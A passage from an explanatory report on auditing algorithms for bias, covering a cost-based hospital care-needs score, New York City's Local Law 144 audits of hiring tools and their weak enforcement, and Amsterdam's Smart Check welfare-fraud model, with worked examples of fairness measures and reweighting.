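3. Compare both targets by group. Sort patients into bands by score, and plot the average of the ideal target in each band, with a separate line for each group. If the lines separate, people with the same score have different needs. Then do the same for the variable the model predicts. If those lines separate too, the model or its training data may be at fault. If they coincide, suspect the choice of target.

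4. Decide whether to retrain, restrict or withdraw. The playbook recommends first retraining on a target closer to the ideal one, then drawing the chart again. If the vendor won't allow that, a hospital could keep a cost score for forecasting its budget and stop using it to rank patients. If no adequate use remains, the committee should suspend or withdraw it.

The playbook lists other tools where the two targets differ:

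| Tool | Ideal target | Actual target | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed-appointment model | patients who choose not to come | anyone who does not come | some groups face more barriers to getting there |
| Emergency triage index | conditions that need immediate attention | a nurse's rating and the resources a patient will use | resource use varies with race and insurance |
| Knee X-ray grade | severity of arthritis | severity that a radiologist sees | radiologists miss some causes of pain |

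The decision also affects which errors matter most. Giving a place in a care programme to the wrong patient denies it to someone else, so the score must measure need accurately. In an emergency department, a first look at a patient takes little time, while missing a heart attack could be fatal. A triage audit should therefore focus on sensitivity in each group.

*AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* suggests how to divide the work for a score like this one. Before launch, the developer and the health system would jointly check the target, under independent audit. The health system would also use its own claims data to compare likely enrolment with clinical need. After launch, the health system would regularly report actual enrolment against need for each group, because even a fair list can lead to unequal enrolment if some patients are harder to reach, don't trust the hospital or speak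 another language.

A chart for each group shows that a gap exists, but not which patients it affects. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the synthetic data released by the 2019 researchers, after converting the cost-based score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The average prediction nearly matched the observed average, at 1.35 conditions against 1.36. But predictions were 0.78 conditions too low for a large cluster of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier illnesses, and too high for the healthier clusters.

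The racial gap had two sources. Black patients were more likely to be in the underestimated cluster (49%, against 33% of white patients), and within it their illness was underestimated by 0.61 more conditions than white patients' illness. If a committee had corrected every score in the cluster by the same amount, it would have addressed the first source but not the second. A model trained on health showed no detectable gap within any cluster, though a small overall gap remained. These results come from synthetic records, so the exact figures may not hold for real patients.

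The choice of groups to audit matters too. Modenesi and colleagues also trained their own model to predict cost, and it overestimated women's illness relative to men's, which an audit of race alone would have missed. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, notes that the evidence is deepest on bias against Black patients and has gaps for other groups. A hospital with many Hispanic or Native American patients can't assume it would find the same pattern.

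Some organisations have no reliable race data. The playbook suggests estimating race from surnames and addresses, as Upstart's monitor had to do, but mistakes in those estimates can distort the result. If a fifth of the patients labelled Black are really white, the labelled group's average number of conditions at the cut-off falls from 4.8 to 4.6, and a fifth of the gap disappears. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that estimated race usually hides part of a disparity in this way but can also create a false one, so a small gap in such an audit is only weak evidence that the score is fair.

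Small hospitals may be able to screen possible targets without a full audit. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that estimates how hard each group's records are for a model to learn. It uses 1,024 patients from the same care-management data, half of them Black. Among high-risk patients, this difficulty differed clearly between Black and white patients' records when the target was cost, but not detectably when it was chronic conditions. The method would have indicated the better target here, but clinicians still have to judge whether a target measures need, because similarity between groups doesn't prove that it does.

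### Use by other organisations, and evidence on repairs

After the study, the researchers offered organisations free help to remove such bias, according to *Research Insights*, a publication of NIHCM, which funded the study. The playbook thanks partners including Blue Cross Blue Shield of North Carolina, Harvard Pilgrim Health Care and the emergency department at Brigham and Women's Hospital.

The playbook describes some of the projects without naming the partner. At one large academic medical centre, emergency doctors and nurses listed the critical conditions they would not want to miss, and the team looked for those conditions in patients' records. The existing triage index caught them much more often in white patients than in Black patients. The team was using this result to prepare a better algorithm. The playbook gives no figures on whether patients' health improved after any of the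 projects, so it is better evidence that organisations can carry out the audit than that patients benefit.

The evidence on repairs in general is also limited. In Gadhoumi and colleagues' review of 35 studies, 30 reported that their repair reduced bias, three reported that it failed, and two saw no effect. Three studies changed the outcome variable, and nine resampled or reweighted the training data. Each research team chose its own definition of success, and none asked patients or clinicians how large a reduction would matter. Studies of failed repairs may also be less likely to be published.

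The review places the 2019 study among the two with no observable effect, which is hard to reconcile with the 84% reduction. A committee therefore can't use the tally to determine which repair works best. Gadhoumi and colleagues conclude that no approach is best everywhere, and that improving one fairness measure can worsen another.

It makes more sense to choose a repair that fits the cause. Giving Black patients more weight in the training data might have helped the model predict their costs, which it already did well. If a model performs badly for a group because the data include few of its members, more data from that group could help, while changing the target might not.

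### When the better target is also wrong

A count of chronic conditions can also miss illness, because patients have to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. The barriers that lower Black patients' costs can therefore keep their illnesses out of the records. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* adds that recorded diagnoses can depend on a clinician's judgement and the resources available. No statistical check against those records would reveal the problem, because the records are the standard of comparison.

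Obermeyer and colleagues concede the point in their playbook but argue that its health measures are far less biased than cost. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) also treats some measurement bias as inevitable, and as most worrying when it skews the target against a vulnerable group. If Black patients' illnesses are more likely to go undiagnosed, the true gap at the cut-off was larger than 26%, and the audit's main finding stands. The objection is a bigger problem for the repair, because a model trained on recorded diagnoses will still tend to overlook people with undiagnosed illnesses.

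One of the playbook's partners found a partial solution when it wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to people with poorly controlled diabetes. The usual approach would have treated anyone without a blood sugar test as healthy. The partner instead trained its model only on people who had been tested, used it to predict results for everyone else, and planned to send home testing kits to the untested people at highest risk. In early results, this high-risk group was disproportionately made up of people of colour and people in poorer neighbourhoods. The tests would provide the missing data and correct the model's errors.

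Committees can also compare several measures of need. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing high-stakes health AI before launch, sets three conditions for such a measure. It must not derive from the variable the model was trained to predict, a clinician must be able to defend it as a sign of need, and it must come from outside the model's input data. Diagnosis counts arguably fail the last condition here, because the cost model used diagnosis codes as inputs. Blood tests come closer to meeting it, and in the 2019 study they mostly led to the same conclusion as diagnosis counts. If the conclusion changes with the measure, the framework advises obtaining a better measure before deciding to stop the system.

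Even a perfect measure of illness might not identify the patients who would gain most from care management. Health systems assume that these are the sickest people, but some of the sickest may be too ill for extra appointments to help, while others with fewer conditions could avoid a hospital stay. Ideally, the score would predict how much each patient would benefit from the programme. Ordinary records can't show this because they contain each patient's outcome either with the programme or without it, not both. If there are more eligible patients than places, a hospital could allocate some places at random and compare the outcomes of patients who do and don't get one.

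## New York City's hiring law: bias audits every year

A few researchers and one hospital audited the care-needs score voluntarily, but New York City requires a simpler kind of audit for hiring software. The City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, no other jurisdiction had yet required bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers must get an independent audit of each tool every year and publish a summary, but the law doesn't require them to act on the findings.

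### Which tools the law covers

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, classify or recommend people for hiring or promotion. The law covers this software only if it is used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. In 2023, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, limited that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other evidence, including a person's decision.

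If a company decides whom to interview by giving a résumé score 40% of the weight and two short tests 30% each, the law applies. If the company weights all three equally, the law doesn't apply, even if the software is the same and the same people get rejected. *Null Compliance* points out that two employers with identical models can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its own process.

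The law covers screening at any stage, not just the final choice, for jobs tied to an office in the city. It doesn't cover software that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply, so these tools can affect who hears about a job, and therefore who applies, without any audit.

### What employers must do

The employer needs an audit less than a year old. The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a significant financial interest in either. The city doesn't license or approve auditors, and the employer or vendor chooses which one to hire. The city's rules address some of the bad incentives, but they fall short of the effective challenge that bank supervisors wanted because they don't test the auditor's competence or give the auditor power to change anything.

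The summary on the employer's website must give the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of applicants and results for each group. At least ten business days before using such a tool, the employer must also notify applicants who live in the city and tell them which qualifications the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process or an accommodation. The rule does not require employers to provide an alternative process, although the law firm DLA Piper describes this as a right to "opt out".

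Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and from $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. A large employer could well worry more about a discrimination lawsuit, and its published audit might help someone bring one.

The law sets no pass mark for the audit. The city's guidance says that the law requires no specific action whatever the results, though other laws still prohibit discrimination. The audit must measure gaps between groups, but nobody has to look for their causes. Health researchers did both when they studied the care-needs score.

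### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give a simple example. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the impact ratio for women is:

40% ÷ 50% = 0.8

This ratio is exactly at the threshold of the four-fifths rule, a federal guideline under which agencies generally treat a rate below four fifths of the highest group's as evidence of "adverse impact". With 39 women instead of 40, the ratio would be 0.78, just below the threshold. But the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against workplace discrimination, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio above 0.8 doesn't rule out illegal discrimination, and a ratio below 0.8 doesn't prove it, because the employer may be able to show that the test measures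 something the job needs.

The rule also doesn't account for sample size. Even if a tool treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap of ten points or more between two groups of 100 about one time in six. Suppose instead that 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply, and the tool advances 50% of the men and 42% of the women. The ratio is 0.84, which passes, even though the tool has advanced 800 fewer women than men, a gap too large to be explained by chance.

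Auditors must calculate the ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The combinations can reveal gaps that don't show up in the broader groups. In the city's own worked example, the lowest ratio by sex is 0.98 and the lowest by race is 0.84, but Native American women have a ratio of 0.79. Only 17 of them applied, though, and if eight had advanced instead of seven, their ratio would have been 0.90. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as Native American women do here, but must justify the omission and still report the group's numbers.

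Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these tools, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Gerchick and colleagues object that employers don't generally use the median as their cut-off. Suppose 500 people from each of two groups apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The audit would report an impact ratio of 1.0, which means no gap between the groups. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 applicants, and 75 of them come from the first group and 25 from the second, the selection rates are 15% and 5%, and the actual ratio is 0.33.

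### When applicants' race or sex is unknown

Many applicants don't state their race or sex. The auditor leaves them out of the ratios but must report how many there are. Upstart's monitor estimated this kind of missing information in lending, but the city doesn't let auditors do so. The ban avoids errors from guessing people's race but leaves the data incomplete.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these gaps could matter. Suppose the tool advanced 80 of the 200 applicants known to belong to a group, and the most successful group's rate was 50%. The reported ratio is 0.8. Another 50 applicants gave no information. If all 50 belong to this group and the tool rejected them all, the group's rate is 80 out of 250:

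80 ÷ (200 + 50) = 32%, and 32% ÷ 50% = 0.64

If it advanced them all, the rate is 130 out of 250:

(80 + 50) ÷ (200 + 50) = 52%, and 52% ÷ 50% = 1.04

A ratio above 1 means this group would have had the highest rate. The audit's ratio of 0.8 is therefore consistent with either a severe disadvantage or none.

These are extreme cases, and Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that one group is unlikely to account for all the missing people. An auditor can narrow the range by finding out how many of the 50 people advanced, which the employer probably knows even though it may not know their race. The top group's rate is fixed at 50% throughout the table.

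| What the auditor assumes or knows about the 50 | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.64 | 1.04 |
| 20 of them belong to the group | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| 25 of them advanced | 0.71 | 0.93 |

The last row doesn't depend on guessing anyone's race. In the worst case, all 25 people who failed to advance belong to the group, and in the best case, all 25 who advanced belong to it. The law doesn't require this calculation, but it takes a few minutes.

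Across the published audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70% of impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the most extreme assumption about them. The figure fell to 28% when Gerchick and colleagues assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, which is probably more realistic.

### What 116 published audits contained

No public agency keeps a collection of the audits. Gerchick and five colleagues spent hundreds of hours over 18 months looking for them on employers' careers pages, in privacy policies, on auditors' websites and through search engines. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the researchers saved permanent copies. By early November 2024, they had 44 reports from 31 organisations. Because a report can cover several tools or jobs, the 44 reports contained 116 audits.

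Some of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on this issue, but the team published its data and code for others to check.

At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. These low ratios all involved race, or race and sex together, not sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four fifths of a white group's. The rest had no clear pattern.

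Low ratios don't show that half the tools discriminate, because chance alone can produce them when groups are small. Suppose a tool advances half of all applicants regardless of group, and an audit covers all 14 combinations of sex and race, with 50 people in each. By chance, the highest rate will typically be about 62% and the lowest about 38%, for a ratio of about 0.6. An unbiased tool would therefore nearly always fail such a test for at least one group. A low ratio in one small group is a reason to collect more data, and it becomes much more worrying if it recurs for the same group year after year.

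The 53% can be consistent with the earlier *Null Compliance* study, where 96% of impact ratios were above 0.8, because that study counted individual ratios. A full audit contains about 23 of them, and if each had a 4% chance of being below 0.8, about six in ten audits would include at least one ratio below 0.8.

Most of the audits had serious gaps in their data, and 83% reported missing race or sex information for some applicants. In several, applicants with missing information far outnumbered those included in the calculation. In 86% of audits, the researchers couldn't find when the employer began using the tool, and in 62% they couldn't find the type of job.

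**Pooled data.** An employer may rely on an audit that combines several employers' data if that employer contributed data or has never used the tool. There is no minimum contribution, and the employers need not be hiring for similar jobs. Suppose one company's tool advances 50% of 500 men and 30% of 500 women, a ratio of 0.6. Other employers in the pool advance 50% of 9,500 men and 48% of 9,500 women. The pooled ratio is 0.94, and the first company can publish that figure on its website. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably published results from the same analyses of tools from the vendor HireVue.

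If there isn't enough real data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data, which can be invented. The city doesn't define how much real data is enough or what test data is acceptable. About 16% of the reports used test data. In some audits, a random-number function generated the applicants' scores. These scores don't depend on an applicant's group, so the ratios tend towards 1 however the tool treats real people. Other test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

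Some auditors and vendors still drew confident conclusions. One auditor reported whether tools had "passed" its standards, even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on any point.

### Employers that publish nothing

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acted as job seekers and checked the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%). Those rates seem very low given how widely employers use hiring software.

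The study does not conclude that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool doesn't influence decisions enough for the law to cover it. It might be waiting for an auditor, or have posted the report where the students didn't find it. Some employers might never have heard of the law, and others might have done an audit but kept it private for fear of a lawsuit. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, and the study calls this uncertainty "null compliance".

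DCWP can find out more than a student can, but it has made little use of that power. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one breach. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible breaches at the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Nobody has confirmed all 17, and a single company may account for more than one. The department also had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

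The department relied mainly on complaints, and its commissioner at the time told the City Council in June 2025 that it had not received many (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The small number of complaints is weak evidence that employers were complying. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. An applicant who receives no notice also has no obvious way to know that software made the decision.

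DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. Mayuga had already testified that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate fully the possible breaches the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which carries out bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's.

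The law doesn't appear to have changed in 2026. In late August, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the official page for employers and applicants, still linked to the original law and the 2023 rule and listed no amendment. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect city employees but does not change private employers' duties.

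Enforcement may be getting stronger. The department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money, more staff and a research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that in October Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws. But the new rules the department had proposed by November concerned hidden fees and customer-service chatbots, so hiring tools may not be its first priority.

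### The case for the law

Before the law, outsiders could learn very little about how commercial hiring tools treated different groups. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, written while the department was drafting its rules, valued the law for making employers account for how their tools treat actual job seekers. Gerchick and colleagues could criticise 116 audits only because employers had published them. *Null Compliance* also credits the law with creating a market for independent auditors. Employers also published plenty of unflattering numbers, such as the 53% figure.

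There is also a reasonable argument for having no pass mark. A fixed limit of 0.8 would fail many unbiased tools with small groups of applicants and pass biased tools with large ones. It would also give employers more reason to choose favourable data or to stop using a tool just before its audit. Disclosure at least lets applicants, journalists and regulators decide which gaps deserve attention, and the city's Commission on Human Rights can still act against discrimination.

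That argument works only if the published numbers describe the employer's own hiring and if most employers that use these tools publish them. Neither seems to be true. An employer that publishes a poor ratio also takes a legal risk that a competitor avoids by publishing nothing. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. The disclosure rule could still be a good foundation, but the city would have to collect the audits centrally and check employers that publish nothing. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool.

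### What a committee should ask for

An employer's AI oversight committee can ask for a much better audit than the law requires, often from the same auditor and with data the employer already has.

The committee should first ask for the employer's own results, separate from those of the vendor's other customers and broken down by main type of job. The auditor should test the employer's real cut-off and a few others near it. If the employer has too few applicants for a firm conclusion, pooled data can help, but the report should show what share came from the employer. The committee should not accept made-up scores as evidence of a tool's effect on people.

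The auditor should report each ratio with the number of people behind it, a margin of error, and the range of values it could take given the missing data. The auditor should also report how applicants of unknown race or sex fared as a group. If most applicants are in that group, the committee might reasonably decide that it doesn't yet have a bias audit, even if its lawyers are satisfied that it has met the city's minimum requirements.

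The law covers only race, ethnicity and sex. Gerchick and colleagues recommend testing for other groups that employers have long discriminated against, such as older, disabled and pregnant applicants. Employers often have little data on disability, but the committee can at least ask how the tool handles a gap in employment or an applicant who needs more time, and whether people who requested an accommodation received one.

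A good impact ratio also doesn't show that a tool is useful. Software that chose applicants at random would have a ratio near 1 in a large sample. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question under civil rights law for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. The committee should therefore ask for validation, such as evidence on whether people with higher scores later did better work. The employer will know this only for people it hired, much as Upstart knew about repayment only for people who got loans. The employer could advance a small random sample of low-scoring applicants to a human interview, without telling the interviewers the scores, and see how many do well.

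The auditor needs enough access to look for causes. Auditors who see only final scores can find a low ratio but may not be able to explain it. If the cause were a question about unbroken work history, for instance, the committee could ask the vendor to remove the question and run the comparison again. *Null Compliance* notes that neither the employer nor its auditor usually has access to the vendor's model and training data. The committee should therefore ask for this access before the employer signs the contract.

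The audit should also name the tool's version and the dates of the data, and the committee should ask for a new audit after any material update rather than wait for the next annual one. Before the results arrive, the committee should write down what would trigger an investigation, a change or a pause, and who must act. A simple rule might be to investigate any gap too large to be explained by chance, whatever the ratio, and to track results for small groups over several years.

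The law firm DLA Piper suggests that employers consider a confidential, legally privileged review of their existing audits. This is a sensible way to find compliance failures before a regulator does. But if only the lawyers see that a tool rejects far more Black applicants than white ones, the people with authority over the tool can't fix it. The committee and its lawyers should agree in advance on how the results will reach those people.

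### Vendors and other states

The city's law makes the employer responsible for getting the audit, even though the vendor built the tool and may have data from hundreds of other customers. *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in a federal court in California, may move some of the responsibility for discrimination to vendors. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against applicants like him at many different employers. In July 2024, the judge let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, but did not decide whether the software discriminated. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes the case as a test of whether vendors can face discrimination claims under state law, and reports that vendor liability was still unsettled in October 2026.

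If Mobley wins, vendors will have a strong reason to test their tools across all their customers, which no single employer can do. A win would not necessarily relieve employers of responsibility, because each employer chooses the cut-off and decides how much weight to give the score, and a tool that is fair at one company may not be at another. Federal enforcement has become less likely. Mills reports a June 2026 federal memo arguing that disparate-impact enforcement conflicts with Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination. Federal regulators have also retreated from disparate impact in lending.

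States have mostly imposed duties other than a published yearly audit. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has banned discriminatory uses, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). California's civil rights regulations have explicitly covered automated hiring systems since October 2025. They require employers to keep related records for four years, and courts can consider whether an employer tested for bias. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes growing pressure from regulators there. Colorado's 2024 AI act, as passed, called for impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and it put duties on both developers and deployers. Lawmakers later postponed its start from February to June 2026, so employers there need to check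 which duties are now in force.

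## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: fairness tests, a pilot and a decision to stop

Amsterdam developed and deployed its own model, Smart Check, to flag welfare applications that might contain serious errors, so that investigators could look into them. The city tested the model for bias, changed it, tried it on real applicants, and stopped when the results were poor. A New York employer, by contrast, can publish a poor audit result and keep using the tool. Amsterdam also let journalists examine the code, the documents and summary results.

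Dutch officials had good reason to be careful, because a national algorithm had contributed to a child care benefits scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. This background and much of what follows come from the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

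### How the model worked

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every benefit application and passes suspicious ones to investigators. The investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the applicant's home, and payments may be late while they investigate. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city. From 2019, the city designed a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. One internal document projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

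Smart Check used 15 inputs, including earlier benefit claims, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs such as postcodes that could stand in for them. It chose an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised a person's score. Seeing this doesn't necessarily mean the score is fair. A reviewer can see that several past addresses raised a score, but not whether migrants tend to have more addresses.

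The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports notes that the city admitted its labels for these cases were open to interpretation. If caseworkers had been too quick to suspect one group, the model could learn to flag that group too often, much as the care-needs score learned from unequal spending. The training cases were also unrepresentative of the people the model would screen. More than half of them were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits.

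Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department, but the model could not refuse anyone a benefit. According to *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check in the Dutch public register of algorithms, one employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigation, another would investigate, and a third would decide. Staff also had training and written instructions meant to stop them from trusting the model too much.

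### Advice and objections

The city carried out a data-protection impact assessment and a separate one on human rights. It consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte, and all three approved the project.

City staff first presented the plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. The council's comments led the city to use fewer inputs and to drop age. But in March 2022 the council called for the whole experiment to end, arguing that it affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city could answer that it was looking for serious errors of every kind, which are more common than fraud. That would weaken the argument based on the 3% figure, but not the council's main objection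 to putting every applicant through a risk model at all.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would have agreed, because its members feared another scandal. *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam*, a page on the city's research site, Open Research Amsterdam, credits the council with "valuable input" but doesn't mention that the council wanted the project to stop, which makes its account of the consultation somewhat misleading.

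Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also objected, warning that correcting the model for migrants as a whole could leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, worse off without anyone noticing. The elected city council had even less influence, since its members learned of the pilot in March 2023, the month the city planned to start it, and nobody asked them to vote.

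### The first test

In May 2022, the city's analysts ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-investigated the applications it had flagged. This had no consequences for the applicants, so it was close to a silent evaluation.

The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also ran the same test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found the opposite bias: they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Without that comparison, the city could not have known whether the model would treat any group better or worse than the caseworkers did.

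The direction of the model's bias also depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives four measures for the first model, where a "true case" is an application that really did warrant investigation:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who were not true cases (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
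| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged (1 minus precision) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants did worse on the last, precision, because the model was more often wrong when it flagged them. An auditor who checked only precision could have reported a bias against Dutch applicants.

The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch applicants in these data were true cases. Both shares are far higher than among ordinary applicants, apparently because the data contained an unusually large number of suspicious files. They also depend on the judgement of city staff, so bias may explain part of the difference between the groups.

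### Why fairness measures conflict

When true cases are more common in one group than another, a model that makes mistakes can't perform equally for both groups on every measure. Suppose one group of 1,000 people has 100 true cases and another group of 1,000 has 200. The model has 60% sensitivity and 50% precision in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 100 | 200 |
| True cases flagged (60%) | 60 | 120 |
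| Wrongly flagged (as many again, since precision is 50%) | 60 | 120 |
| People who are not true cases | 900 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 60 ÷ 900 = 6.7% | 120 ÷ 800 = 15% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 6% | 12% |

An honest applicant in group B is more than twice as likely to face an investigation as one in group A, though the model finds the same share of true cases in both groups and a flag is equally reliable in both. The general relationship is:

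false positive rate = sensitivity × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × (true cases ÷ other people)

If sensitivity and precision are the same in both groups, only the last term differs. It is 100 ÷ 900 in group A and 200 ÷ 800 in group B. The false positive rates can then be equal only if true cases are equally common in both groups, or if the model makes no false alarms or finds no true cases.

The arithmetic rules out complete equality on all the measures, but a model can still improve on several at once. A more accurate model has fewer false alarms in both groups, so it can narrow the gaps in false positive rate and precision together. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the conflict when it argues that reducing the gap on one measure will always widen it on another.

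Amsterdam chose the second measure in the earlier table, the share of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flags. Officials reasoned that an unjustified investigation is the main harm, so groups should bear it equally. They rejected the measure based on precision because they thought it reflected the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

This is a reasonable choice for a system that exposes people to investigation, but it has drawbacks. To bring group B's share down to group A's 6%, the city could wrongly flag only 60 people in group B. If it still found 120 true cases there, precision would be 67% in group B and 50% in group A, so a flag would be stronger evidence in group B. If it kept precision at 50%, it would find only 60 of group B's 200 true cases. Either way, honest people in group B would still be slightly more likely to be wrongly flagged than those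 in group A, at 60 out of 800 (7.5%) against 6.7%.

No formula can decide which of these outcomes is fairest. Hilde Weerts of Eindhoven University of Technology examined fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. She explains in *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article in her university's news site, Cursor, that these methods can measure a gap but can't determine whether it is justified, which people to compare, or how the gap affects people. The institute advises organisations to have at least a lawyer, an expert in the field and a data scientist do the analysis together.

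### Reweighting the training data

The Smart Check team knew that the city would cancel the project if the bias remained. It used reweighting, which makes some training records count for more and others for less. Suppose the data contain 100 people with Western nationalities, 40 of them labelled worth investigating, and 100 people with non-Western nationalities, 60 of them labelled that way. One common method chooses weights that give both groups the same share:

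| | Worth investigating | Not worth investigating |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 40 × 1.25 = 50 | 60 × 0.83 = 50 |
| Non-Western | 60 × 0.83 = 50 | 40 × 1.25 = 50 |

In the weighted data, nationality no longer helps predict the label, so the model is less likely to rely on proxies for nationality. The city adjusted its weights in the same directions as in this example.

On the test data, this seemed to work. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrongful flags, as did Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

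But the city had corrected only for nationality. Men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, and the gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew. Full-time parents had already faced a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap widened too. It was found by the journalists, since the city's own bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

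The city then wrote in the public register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on "almost all sensitive characteristics", and that it judged applications better than staff did. Both claims were based on past applications. The city seems to have gone straight to a live pilot. A second silent run, using the corrected model on new applications, might have revealed the pilot's problems before they affected anyone.

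### The live pilot

The city's register entry dates the pilot from April to July 2023, while Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August that year. Nearly 1,600 applications went through the model, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

The bias reversed direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The city had built it to flag fewer people than caseworkers had, but it flagged more, and a flagged application was hardly more likely to need investigation than before.

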